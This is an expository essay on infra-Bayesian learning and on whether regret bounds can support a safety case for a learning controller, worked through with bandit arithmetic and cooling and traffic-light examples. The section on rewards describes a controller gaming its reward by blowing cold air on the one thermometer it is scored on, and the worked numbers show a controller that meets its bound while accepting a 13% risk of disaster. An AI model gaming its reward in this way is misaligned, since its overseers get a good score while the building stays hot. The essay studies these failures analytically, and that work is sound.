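# Infra-Bayesian regret bounds and what they can support in an alignment argument

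## Regret bounds, infra-Bayesian learning and the agenda behind them

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for an agent whose hypotheses do not describe its world completely. Vanessa Kosoy, of the mathematics faculty at the Technion in Haifa, developed it with Alex Appel from 2020 onwards. It is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a larger research programme that aims for AI systems whose good behaviour their designers can prove. The theory's main results so far are regret bounds, which are theorems that limit how much reward a learner loses over a stated time because it did not know its environment in advance. Such theorems are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. Unusually, Kosoy wants to use them to support the claim that a powerful AI system will do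 what people want.

### Regret

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payouts the player does not know. Learning theorists call the options arms, after the lever of a slot machine. Suppose arm A pays one coin with probability 0.6 and arm B pays one coin with probability 0.5. Someone who knew this would pull A every time and expect 60 coins from 100 rounds. A player who alternates between the arms expects 55, and the five-coin difference is that player's regret.

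In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) defines regret over N rounds as N times the expected reward of the best arm, minus the expected total reward that the player's policy collects. The first term is the benchmark that the learner has to match.

How fast regret grows matters more than its size at any one time. The alternating player never learns, and loses 5 coins in 100 rounds, 50 in 1,000 and 500 in 10,000. A more sensible player tries each arm ten times and then stays with the one that paid more. The trial loses one coin in expectation. But the player picks the wrong arm about a third of the time (if a coin toss settles ties), and then loses a tenth of a coin every round. On average, the total loss is about 33 coins after 1,000 rounds and 328 after 10,000, so regret still grows in proportion to time. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding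 Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates the same failure with a famished bird that always steps on whichever seed lever looks best so far, and may never discover a better one.

So the player has to keep exploring, but less and less over time. The standard algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of 2√(ln N / t), where t is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, and then pulls the arm with the highest score. The bonus makes the score deliberately optimistic. The chosen arm may turn out to be good, and if it doesn't, pulling it provides information that lowers its score. A worse arm can therefore be pulled only a limited number of times before its score falls below that of the best arm.

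With K arms and rewards between −1 and +1, UCB's expected regret after N rounds is at most 8√(K·N·ln N) + 3K, whatever the payout distributions. For any policy, some set of payouts also forces a regret of at least a tenth of √(K·N). With two arms, the formulas give these figures.

| Rounds | Upper bound on UCB's regret | Upper bound per round | Worst-case regret that no policy can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
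| 100 | 249 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3,440 | 0.34 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 42,058 | 0.042 | 141 |
| 100,000,000 | 485,583 | 0.005 | 1,414 |

Total regret never stops growing, but it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In this sense, the learner approaches the benchmark. When rewards lie between −1 and +1, the learner cannot fall short by more than 2 per round, so the bound of 2.49 in the first row rules out nothing. A theorem can be true, and its bound can even grow at close to the best possible rate, without ruling anything out for the first few hundred rounds.

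### Realizability, and why it fails

Every regret bound comes with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world among which the learner must find a true one. For the two arms, the class contains every pair of fixed payout distributions. The setting is realizable if the class contains the exact true environment, and non-realizable otherwise. A proof that assumes realizability doesn't apply in a non-realizable setting.

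When none of a Bayesian observer's hypotheses is true, the damage to its predictions varies. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with an observer who assumes that a coin has some fixed but unknown bias, spreads probability over the possible biases (the prior), and updates it as evidence comes in. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the predictions converge on it. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the predictions settle at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation among the observer's hypotheses. The predictions do worse on a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the observer has seen five heads and puts the chance of another at two thirds, but the next eight flips are all tails. Much the same happens at the end of every block, and since the blocks double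 in length, the observer stays wrong for longer each time.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that making the hypothesis class larger cannot solve this problem in general. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent itself, and therefore "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A world that contains the agent, and perhaps more powerful agents, is even bigger. On this view, an ordinary Bayesian agent wrongly assigns probability one to the world being computationally simple.

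Vinayak Pathak, a learning theorist who is now Kosoy's co-author, once questioned a step in this argument. He suggested that a learner might not need to simulate a hypothesis to find out that it is true. His example has two hypotheses about a function that labels graphs with numbers. Under the first, the label is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Computing either number is intractable in general. But a learner who may choose the graph can ask for the label of one in which every point is connected to every other. That label is the number of points under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so a single query shows which is true.

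The example is correct, and it shows that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class, not on its individual members. A reply under Gelb's essay grants this but calls it mostly immaterial. To defend realizability for the real world, someone would need a class that they can write down without already knowing everything, that a feasible algorithm can learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems very unlikely, though nobody has proved it impossible.

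Even in small worlds, other agents make it harder to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the true environment. Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H, which contains only fixed habits such as playing heads 70% of the time. To do well against every fixed habit, Alice has to watch Bob and adapt. Her adaptive strategy is not a fixed habit, so it lies outside H and Bob's hypotheses do not include it. Enlarging H to include Alice's strategy only helps if some strategy in the larger class does well against everything in that class, and there is no general reason to expect one.

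A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a nonzero probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural and general class H that contains a good learner for H. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes it as still open. The partial solutions use reflective oracles, idealised devices that let agents reason about one another without an infinite regress. There are many reflective oracles, however, and Kosoy (2023) objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that these solutions need every agent to use the same one, as if the agents had been centrally designed to be compatible.

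Learning theory usually handles non-realizability with an agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumption about the environment and ensures only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given list. This approach has produced a rich theory of classification but has worked badly for agents that act over time. Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires an unmanageable amount of data, and that only very simple cases have good bounds. Infra-Bayesianism handles non-realizability differently.

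### Credal sets and the maximin value

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits. An agent might suspect that every even-numbered bit is zero but have no idea about the odd ones, which could follow a rule far too complex for it to compute. The set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are zero expresses this hypothesis exactly. A single distribution can't, because it has to assign some probability to every pattern of odd bits.

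A set of this kind is a credal set, which Kosoy and Pathak define as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does any mixture of them. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, say from 0.30 to 0.45. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets well before anyone applied them to AI alignment. Kosoy and Appel mainly added the connection to reinforcement learning and a generalisation of credal sets that keeps an agent's plans consistent as it updates on evidence.

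An agent with a credal set cannot maximise its expected reward, because different distributions in the set give different expectations. Infra-Bayesianism uses maximin instead. The agent finds each option's lowest expected reward across the set, then chooses the option for which this is highest. That highest figure is the maximin value. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst distribution.

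Gelb gives an example in which this rule and the Bayesian one lead to different choices. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is yes with probability one half, independently of the other. In every round Omega asks one of them, and the player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian and assumes that his bet has no influence on the right answer. He gives himself a one-half chance of being right on either question, so he expects a bet to earn 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and he bets. But Omega knows both the answers and how Bob would bet on each question, and it asks one he would get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right on both questions, which has probability one quarter, so his actual expected return is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round.

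Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, starts from a credal set containing every distribution in which the two answers are fair and independent, and Omega's choice of question may depend on them in any way. Whatever bets she plans, Omega chooses against her under some member of the set, and the worst case is −$0.475. Declining is worth zero under every member, so she declines.

Bob could adopt a prior on which his bets influence the answers, which Gelb considers an odd causal picture but which would be profitable here. A Bayesian with broad enough hypotheses might also learn to stop betting after a long run of losses. But Omega out-computes Bob, so no hypothesis that Bob can run describes Omega exactly, and the theorems that would guarantee his eventual success do not apply. Ingrid's safety has a drawback too, because if Omega were in fact choosing the question by tossing a coin, she would still refuse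 every bet and forgo 5 cents a round.

The definition of regret now needs a new benchmark. In the setting that Kosoy and Pathak call robust bandits, each hypothesis assigns to every arm a credal set of possible outcomes. One hypothesis is true and the learner does not know which. In each round the learner pulls an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from the true credal set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Write V* for the maximin value of a single round under the true hypothesis. Regret over T rounds is then

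R_T = T·V* − (expected total reward).

Regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but, like the learner, doesn't know what the adversary will do. Suppose again that there are two arms. Arm A pays a coin with a probability between 0.30 and 0.45, and arm B with probability exactly 0.35. The worst case is 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so V* is 0.35 and the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 350 coins. If the adversary always sets A's probability to 0.30, a player who pulls only A collects 300 coins and has a regret of 50. If the adversary always sets it to 0.45, the highest value the credal set allows, the same player collects 450 and has a regret of −100. This kind of regret can therefore be negative, whereas regret in the ordinary bandit cannot.

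A regret bound in this setting limits R_T for every hypothesis in the class and for everything the adversary may do under that hypothesis. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward is at least V* minus an error that shrinks as T grows. Kosoy proved a bound that grows in proportion to √T for a large family of bandits. The proof assumes less than realizability, since a hypothesis no longer has to describe the world completely, though its partial description must still be true. The guaranteed reward is also smaller. Ingrid's maximin value is zero, so she has zero regret even though she passes up $50 over 1,000 rounds from a coin-tossing Omega.

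### The aim of the agenda

Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, with regret central from the start, and restated it in 2023. If the reward function captures what people want, a bound on regret is to some extent a guarantee of alignment, so proving that a design is aligned would mean proving a suitable regret bound. In 2018 Kosoy wanted this to lead to a quantitative theory of risk whose mathematical assumptions were either proved or backed by the kind of evidence that supports the main conjectures of computational complexity. One reason for this strict standard was that humanity might get only one attempt.

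The 2023 restatement describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to construct models in which they can prove that a particular AI design is aligned or unaligned, or at least state rigorous and well-supported conjectures about it. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure reduces the question of whether messages are safe to whether the model's assumptions hold. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption. The assumptions can still fail in banal ways, such as when a user's password is their birthday, and Kosoy accepts that someone would have to check just as meticulously that a real AI system matches its model.

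The same essay explains why Kosoy wants guarantees that hold for each hypothesis separately. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average across a large collection of possible universes, but people live in only one, and the agent could still do badly there. A bound that covers every hypothesis in the class also gives the speed of learning, which matters if, for instance, an AI is supposed to learn human values from limited evidence.

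The comparison with cryptography seems right about where the doubt lies, but it may understate how much remains. A model of an AI system acting in the world has to cover people and physics as well as the algorithm, and Kosoy expects that checking it may require cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Commenting on a different framework that also proves its guarantees inside a model of the world, Pathak wrote that if nobody knows what happens when the real world deviates from the model, "then we have a problem". Some deviations are already known. Most regret bounds assume that there are no traps, states from which the agent cannot return and in which it permanently loses reward, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) acknowledges that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do where traps may exist. Ordinary bounds also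 don't cover agents that care about things they never observe, which is one motivation for infra-Bayesian physicalism, another of Kosoy's frameworks. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, much less sure that the solution would arrive in time, and clear that most of the work lay ahead.

A proof of this sort naturally belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. A case for a system that schedules deliveries doesn't show that the same system can safely run a power station. The conclusion is only as secure as the premises and the steps that connect them. Suppose an operator wants to let a learning system control the cooling of a building. One premise might be a theorem that, for every hypothesis in a given class, the algorithm's regret after T rounds is below a certain figure. The operator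 would also need other premises, for example that the building behaves as one of those hypotheses allows, that the reward reflects what the occupants need, and that the installed software is the algorithm in the theorem. A reviewer could accept the proof and still reject the case because nobody had measured how the building behaves in a heatwave.

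## What a regret bound would have to say to support a safety claim

Suppose the operator of the cooling system wants to use a regret bound for its learning algorithm to argue that the system is safe. The operator might reason that low regret means the controller will collect nearly as much reward as the benchmark. The operator might then conclude that the controller will not cause a catastrophe, such as a fire in the plant room, because that would lose a lot of reward.

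Each step relies on something that the theorem leaves out, and "nearly as much" could mean almost anything until somebody puts in the numbers. The argument needs seven more premises:

1. Coverage: the installed system runs the algorithm in the theorem.
2. Membership: the building, and everything that affects it, satisfies some hypothesis in the class.
3. Benchmark: a system that performs about as well as the benchmark cannot also be causing catastrophes.
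4. Irreversibility: the bound still holds when some mistakes are permanent.
5. Values: the reward measures what the users care about.
6. Size: the constants are small enough, and the period long enough, for the bound to rule out something bad before it happens.
7. Feasibility: a real computer can run the algorithm fast enough to make each decision on time.

### Whether the theorem applies at all

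A regret bound can stop applying after a small change to the algorithm. The proof of UCB's regret bound, for example, uses the particular constant in its exploration bonus. An engineer who thinks the controller experiments too much might halve the bonus and get a better controller, but the theorem as stated would not cover it. Models trained by gradient descent are much further from what these theorems cover, since they don't run any of the algorithms in them.

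Membership in the hypothesis class matters because low regret inside the class implies very little about behaviour outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a deliberately foolish agent. In each round, the agent takes action X, which has a loss of 0, or action Y, which has a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, so under every hypothesis the chance of seeing a 1 depends only on the latest action. The agent takes Y while its observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and switches permanently to X when the pattern first breaks.

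If the observations are coin tosses, the alternating pattern soon breaks and the agent loses about 2 in total, however long it runs. Its loss is not much greater on any other bandit. This is extremely low regret by the standards of learning theory. But if the observations keep alternating, like those of a sensor that reports day and night, the agent takes Y forever.

Enlarging the class doesn't solve the problem. Once the class includes simple machines that alternate, this agent no longer has low regret, but a similar agent could still fail on a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one that no square number above 1 divides) and a 0 everywhere else. The sequence follows a simple rule, but every hypothesis in the larger class assigns it a very low probability. According to the post itself, the example feels contrived, because real algorithms may have no reason to contain such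 odd failure modes. That may well be right, but someone would have to establish it about the algorithm separately from the regret bound.

### Counting catastrophes

Suppose that coverage and membership hold and that the bound is good. The controller makes one decision a minute for T = 1,000,000 minutes, a little under two years. Each minute's reward lies between 0 and 1, the benchmark V* is 0.9 per round, and the theorem limits the regret R_T to 10,000. (These numbers, and the formulas and tables built on them, are the author's own arithmetic, not published results.) The benchmark total is 900,000, so the controller's expected total is at least 890,000, or almost 99% of the benchmark.

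Whether this is safe depends on how much reward the controller loses in a catastrophe. Suppose it loses one round's reward. A controller that earns 0.9 in every round except 11,111 catastrophic ones, in which it earns nothing, has a regret of 11,111 × 0.9, or about 10,000. So the bound permits about 11,000 catastrophes.

Even this assumes that the benchmark policy causes no catastrophes. If every round pays 1 for normal operation or 0 for a catastrophe, a benchmark of 0.9 means that the best available policy causes a catastrophe in a tenth of rounds. A learner with zero regret would then cause about 100,000 catastrophes over a million rounds. A high V* helps only if we also know what accounts for the gap between V* and 1.

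Making the penalty for a catastrophe much larger doesn't reduce the number of catastrophes the bound permits, because the theorems assume a fixed range of rewards. Kosoy uses −1 to +1 and rescales any other finite range to fit. If a catastrophe scores −1,000 instead of 0, the range becomes about a thousand times as wide, and converting the bound back into the original units makes it about a thousand times as large. Each catastrophe also adds about a thousand times as much regret, so the bound still permits about 10,000 catastrophes.

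Bounds that use the gap between the best arm and the next best give a tighter limit. With K arms and a gap g, UCB's regret over N rounds is at most 16K·ln N / g + 3K. Suppose there are two arms, one that always pays +1 and one that always causes a catastrophe and pays −1. The gap is 2, so regret over a million rounds is at most about 227. This allows at most about 113 catastrophes, far fewer than 11,000, but UCB begins by pulling every arm once, so it always causes at least one.

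Some uses can tolerate this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) restricts its argument to low-stakes contexts, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. A delivery company might well accept 11,000 late parcels in a million. The sketch suggests that even some very consequential work could qualify, such as alignment research by early but powerful AI systems under careful conditions. But its argument no longer holds when a single action can do unacceptable damage, partly because developers can't then rely on further training during deployment to correct the system.

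### When one mistake ends everything

Suppose instead that a catastrophe ends all later reward, and let p be the probability of one in the first half of the period. In an ordinary bandit, no arm has an expected reward above V*. Assume that the same is true here in every round before a catastrophe. The first half then yields at most V*·T/2 in expectation. The second half yields at most (1 − p)·V*·T/2, because with probability p there is nothing left to collect. Adding the two gives

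expected total reward ≤ V*·T·(1 − p/2).

Regret is V*·T minus the expected total reward, so it is at least V*·T·p/2. Rearranging gives

p ≤ 2R_T / (V*·T) = 20,000 / 900,000 ≈ 2.2%.

This is a real safety conclusion, though a 2.2% chance of a fire within the first year would be too high for most buildings. The bound also does little to rule out late catastrophes. A controller that is certain to burn the building down 11,111 minutes (about a week) before the end loses only 10,000 in reward and still satisfies the bound. An operator could address this by proving the bound for a much longer period than they plan to use the system.

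The calculation also assumes that the bound holds in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Ordinary regret theorems assume there are no such traps, because an agent that learns by trial and error may have to make a fatal mistake to discover that it is fatal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that the usual aim of bringing average regret to zero implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. The paper counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle.

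A different proposed measure defines each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's score is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. Regret is a mentor's score minus the agent's.

The choice between a sum and a product matters a great deal. Suppose the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one in each round. Over a million rounds, the agent's shortfall adds up to only 10, a thousandth of what the cooling system's bound allows. But its probability of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 0.005%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk per round would have to be no more than about one in 100 million.

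Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the run gets longer, which they call subconstant regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this requirement concerns the planned length of the run, so an agent doesn't have to take back regret it has already incurred. An agent designed for two million rounds should incur less total regret than one designed for a million, so the designer has to choose the algorithm's settings to suit the planned length. A theorem of this kind would satisfy the irreversibility condition, which a bound proportional to √T does not.

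### When the world pays more than the benchmark

The 2.2% figure depends on the expected reward in a round never exceeding V*. An infra-Bayesian bound uses the maximin value as its benchmark, and the actual world may give higher expected rewards than that worst case. Those rewards are then limited only by the top of the range, which is 1.

The first half now yields at most T/2 in expectation and the second half at most (1 − p)·T/2, so

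expected total reward ≤ T·(1 − p/2).

The regret bound guarantees an expected total of at least V*·T − R_T. This can't be more than the maximum just derived, so V*·T − R_T ≤ T·(1 − p/2), and therefore

p ≤ 2(1 − V*) + 2R_T/T = 0.20 + 0.02 = 22%.

The limit is ten times as high as before. Most of it comes from the difference between V* and 1, which learning does not reduce. The table below shows this for a learner whose regret is 10√T, or 10,000 after a million rounds.

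| Rounds | Regret | Catastrophes permitted if each costs one round | Limit on a fatal catastrophe in the first half, ordinary benchmark | The same limit, maximin benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,111 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,111 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 111,111 | 0.22% | 20.2% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 | 0.022% | 20.02% |

The surplus problem is that reward above the maximin value can offset a disaster. Even with zero regret, V* would have to exceed 0.995 to bring the maximin limit below 1%.

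The 22% limit is derived using only the reward in the actual world. A theorem that covers every adversary gives a somewhat tighter limit, because it must also hold if the world gives high rewards for half the period and then turns as bad as the hypothesis allows. The second half then yields at most (1 − p)·V*·T/2, and the limit falls to (1 − V*)/V* + 2R_T/(V*·T), or about 13%. It can't fall much further, because a controller can satisfy the bound while taking a 13% risk of destroying everything. Suppose the controller already knows the best policy and runs the building properly, except that it takes this risk once if each of the first 500,000 minutes gives the full reward of 1. If the world gives only 0.9 per minute from then on, the expected total is 500,000 + 0.87 × 450,000 = 891,500, which satisfies the bound. If the world continues to give 1, the expected total is 935,000 and the regret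 is −35,000, so the controller beats its benchmark despite the 13% risk of disaster.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the same problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It's raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which is what it expects of a world run by Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent takes this for a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than an unburned hand, so they can't be a trick. The agent has no plan for a world this pleasant, and so no reason not to touch the stove.

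A commenter on the post objected that the agent would touch the stove to explore, as every learner must, and that early chemists may also have looked foolish to other people. The post's author answered that this agent had finished exploring, since it had burned its hand many times, and that it was strange for good weather to remove a guarantee about stoves. The commenter then conceded that an infra-Bayesian regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. An algorithm like UCB picks a plausible hypothesis and follows a good policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

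If the natural algorithm is safe because of how it chooses its policies, a safety case needs a theorem about those choices. As a candidate, the reply proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the world. This would exclude rules such as "behave well unless something nice happens", which are optimal only because the nice thing never happens in the worst case. But the same reply withdrew the proposal because two hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can both be true of the same world, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both.

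The exchange ended with the suggestion that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit. An agent with a perfect model of its environment wouldn't touch the stove when "pleasantly surprised", because nothing would surprise it. This is a reasonable account of learning, but it doesn't help an operator if touching the stove once could cause a catastrophe.

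More detailed hypotheses do reduce the surplus, as the square-free sequence illustrates. Suppose that each 1 the agent sees gives it a loss of 10, each 0 gives no loss, and the foolish action Y still adds a loss of 1. About 61% of positions in the sequence hold a 1. If the agent's only true hypothesis is that anything may happen, the worst case is a 1 in every position. The actual sequence gives a loss about 3.9 per round lower, so the agent can take Y every round and still do better than the worst case. If we add the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0, the worst case has a 1 in two thirds of positions, and the surplus shrinks to a little under 0.6 per round. This is less than the loss from Y, so a low-regret learner can't keep taking it. The new hypothesis has this effect without describing the sequence completely, because it accounts for most of the difference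 between the original worst case and the actual sequence.

How detailed the hypotheses would need to be for the real world is an open question. The post considers a shortcut in which the agent assumes that events unrelated to the stove cause it at most some amount of loss on average. The averaging period is hard to specify. If the hypothesis guarantees at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck eventually falsifies it. If it guarantees an average over the agent's whole life, the agent may need a large part of that life to test it. An agent that allows such hypotheses would also have to consider one in which the stove burns people for half of the agent's lifetime and then turns things to gold.

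Rewarding only safety also removes the surplus. If every round without a catastrophe earns a reward of exactly 1, and the true hypothesis guarantees that some policy is always safe, then V* is 1, which is also the highest possible reward per round. Both formulas then give 2R_T/T, or 2%. But this reward gives the controller no incentive to cool the building, so the operator would need another way to get useful work out of it.

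### Whether the reward is the right one

A controller rewarded for a low reading on one thermometer can earn the full reward by blowing cold air on that thermometer. Low regret does not prevent this, because regret is measured against the best policy for the reward as defined, and that policy may be the one that cools the thermometer and leaves the rooms hot. If so, a better learner will find it sooner.

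The users may also care about something the agent never observes, such as how many people have malaria. One workaround, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* finds inadequate, is to reward the agent for the expected number of healthy people, given what it has observed. But an expectation averages over possible worlds, while a regret bound is supposed to hold in the actual one. Suppose no clinic reports any malaria, and the designers' prior gives a 99% probability to a world where the disease has gone and 1% to a world where the clinics have stopped reporting. The agent gets nearly full reward in both worlds, so in the second it could have no regret even if everyone were ill.

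### Bounds that come too late

A bound can satisfy all the conditions so far and still be too large to help. Kosoy quotes a standard theorem for bandits in which an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of D features. The regret after N rounds is at most D·√(3072·N·(ln N)³) + 2. With ten features, this bound falls below the trivial limit of 2 per round only after about 640 million rounds, or about 1,200 years at one decision a minute. At the same rate, it would take nearly 200 million years to guarantee an average regret of no more than 0.01 per round.

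Much of this comes from the proof rather than the problem. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than D√N, so the bound's growth rate is close to the best possible, but it may be possible to reduce the constant and the logarithms a lot. A bound of exactly D√N would be 10,000 after a million rounds, the figure assumed for the cooling system.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows with a password game that better proofs can't help in every case. An agent types a string of zeros and ones into a terminal, one digit per round, and the terminal checks the password only when it is complete. If the password is right, the agent gets a reward of 1 in every round until it chooses to restart. If it's wrong, the agent starts again, so no mistake is permanent.

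A 40-bit password has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each wrong guess rules out only itself. The agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average, which takes about 17 years at a thousand attempts per second.

The game is nevertheless simple. A few rules and 40 digits describe it completely, and someone who knows the password can get from any state to any other in about 40 steps. Kosoy considered it natural to hope for a regret bound of roughly K^α·τ^β·T^δ, where K is the length of the description, τ is the number of steps needed to get around the environment, and α, β and δ are constants, with δ below 1. If K and τ are both 40, α and β are 1, and δ is one half, the bound is 1,600·√T, or 16 million after 100 million rounds. By then the agent has tried 2.5 million passwords, about one in 440,000 of those possible. It has almost certainly earned nothing, so its regret is close to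 100 million, well above the bound. With other constants, the bound would still fail for a long enough password, because the number of possible passwords doubles with every digit.

Kosoy blames the usual definition of a guarantee rather than the agent, since no agent could guess any faster. Failing to guess a password also isn't dangerous. But a uniform regret bound has to hold for the hardest hypothesis in the class, so if the class contains password games, the bound will be useless for the cooling system even if nothing in the building resembles a password. Letting the bound vary with the hypothesis could add a factor of 2^K, which is about a trillion for a 40-bit description.

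Membership and size therefore trade off, because a richer class is more likely to contain a true description of the building but also more likely to contain a hypothesis that takes centuries to learn.

A richer class also makes the algorithm harder to run. A plant with 100 valves, each either open or shut, has about 10³⁰ possible states. If the agent's model has no further structure, the computing time and data it needs grow with the number of states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that researchers know efficient algorithms for some classes, but that these classes exclude permanent mistakes, usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and are too poor to describe the real world in any detail. If permanent mistakes are allowed, finding even an approximately Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even when the agent has only a few hypotheses and all of them are deterministic. So there is probably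 no efficient method for the general case.

Kosoy hopes to find a prior that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world, and allows an efficient learner with a good regret bound wherever mistakes are reversible. A reply under the performance-guarantees post calls it natural to assume that such a prior exists, partly because simple deep-learning algorithms already work well across many domains. Their success is some evidence for the assumption, but the prior can't be used in a proof until someone has specified it.

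## Imprecise bandits: the first regret theorem for an infra-Bayesian learner

Kosoy's theorem on imprecise bandits is a good first test of the seven conditions, because the setting is simple and the proof is complete. It comes from a master's thesis, which Kosoy announced in *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) and called the first attempt to prove a nontrivial regret bound for infra-Bayesian learning. Tian and colleagues had published a comparable bound in 2021, but they were studying zero-sum games and didn't present it as a result about infra-Bayesian learning. Kosoy's result helped check, in a toy model, that infra-Bayesian agents don't need an unmanageable amount of data.

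### The game

An imprecise bandit is the same as a robust bandit, in which an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from the credal set that the true hypothesis gives for the chosen arm. The adversary may react to everything so far, including the arm the learner has just pulled. Kosoy mainly uses "adversary" as a metaphor for whatever the designers can't model.

The benchmark for regret here is the maximin value. The standard theory of adversarial bandits compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight, but that comparison makes no sense in this setting. The adversary picks an outcome only for the arm the learner pulls, so there is no fact about what reward the other arms would have given. Kosoy accepts that the maximin value is a weaker standard, but notes that stronger kinds of regret are often intractable in zero-sum games.

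### Traffic lights for three roads

One of Kosoy's examples is a system that controls a city's traffic lights. In the simplest version, one road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach and another to the cinema. A third road, DE, crosses both. Every day the controller sets how long each light stays red and green, then counts the trips on each road. It tries to keep the total waiting time low.

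The expected number of trips on the DE road and the expected number out of the neighbourhood each stay the same from day to day, but the controller knows neither. How the residents divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, and nobody has a model of this. So no single distribution, known or unknown, describes a day's traffic, and ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply. Standard adversarial theory doesn't help either. There are infinitely many light settings, and the reward needn't vary smoothly with the setting, since one more second of red might send everyone to the cinema.

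To illustrate the maximin value with invented numbers, suppose 800 residents go out every day, 200 cars use the DE road, and each light has a 60-second cycle with between 10 and 50 seconds of red. If a light is red for *a* seconds per cycle, a driver who arrives at a random moment finds it red with probability *a*/60 and then waits *a*/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is *a*²/120 seconds. The table gives the total waiting time per day, in seconds, for three settings.

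| Red light for residents at the beach crossing | Red light for residents at the cinema crossing | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 50 s | 4,967 | 20,673 |
| 20 s | 20 s | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 s | 30 s | 9,000 | 9,000 |

If everyone has gone to the beach all summer, a controller that fits one distribution to its data will choose the setting in the top row. On the first rainy day, when everyone goes to the cinema, drivers wait more than four times as long. With 20 seconds at both crossings, the total wait is 8,000 seconds however many residents go to each place, and no other setting has a better worst case. The maximin value V* is therefore −8,000. This is easy to calculate from the two daily totals, but the learner has to discover those totals while the lights are running.

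### Hypotheses made of equations

The theorem only covers hypotheses that fix certain averages exactly and leave everything else open. In the traffic example, each hypothesis consists of two equations, one giving the expected number of DE trips and the other the expected number of beach and cinema trips combined. The adversary may use any distribution that satisfies both. The equations must be linear, and a finite list of numbers must be enough to specify each hypothesis. The proof also assumes that the reward is convex in the outcome and doesn't change too steeply with it.

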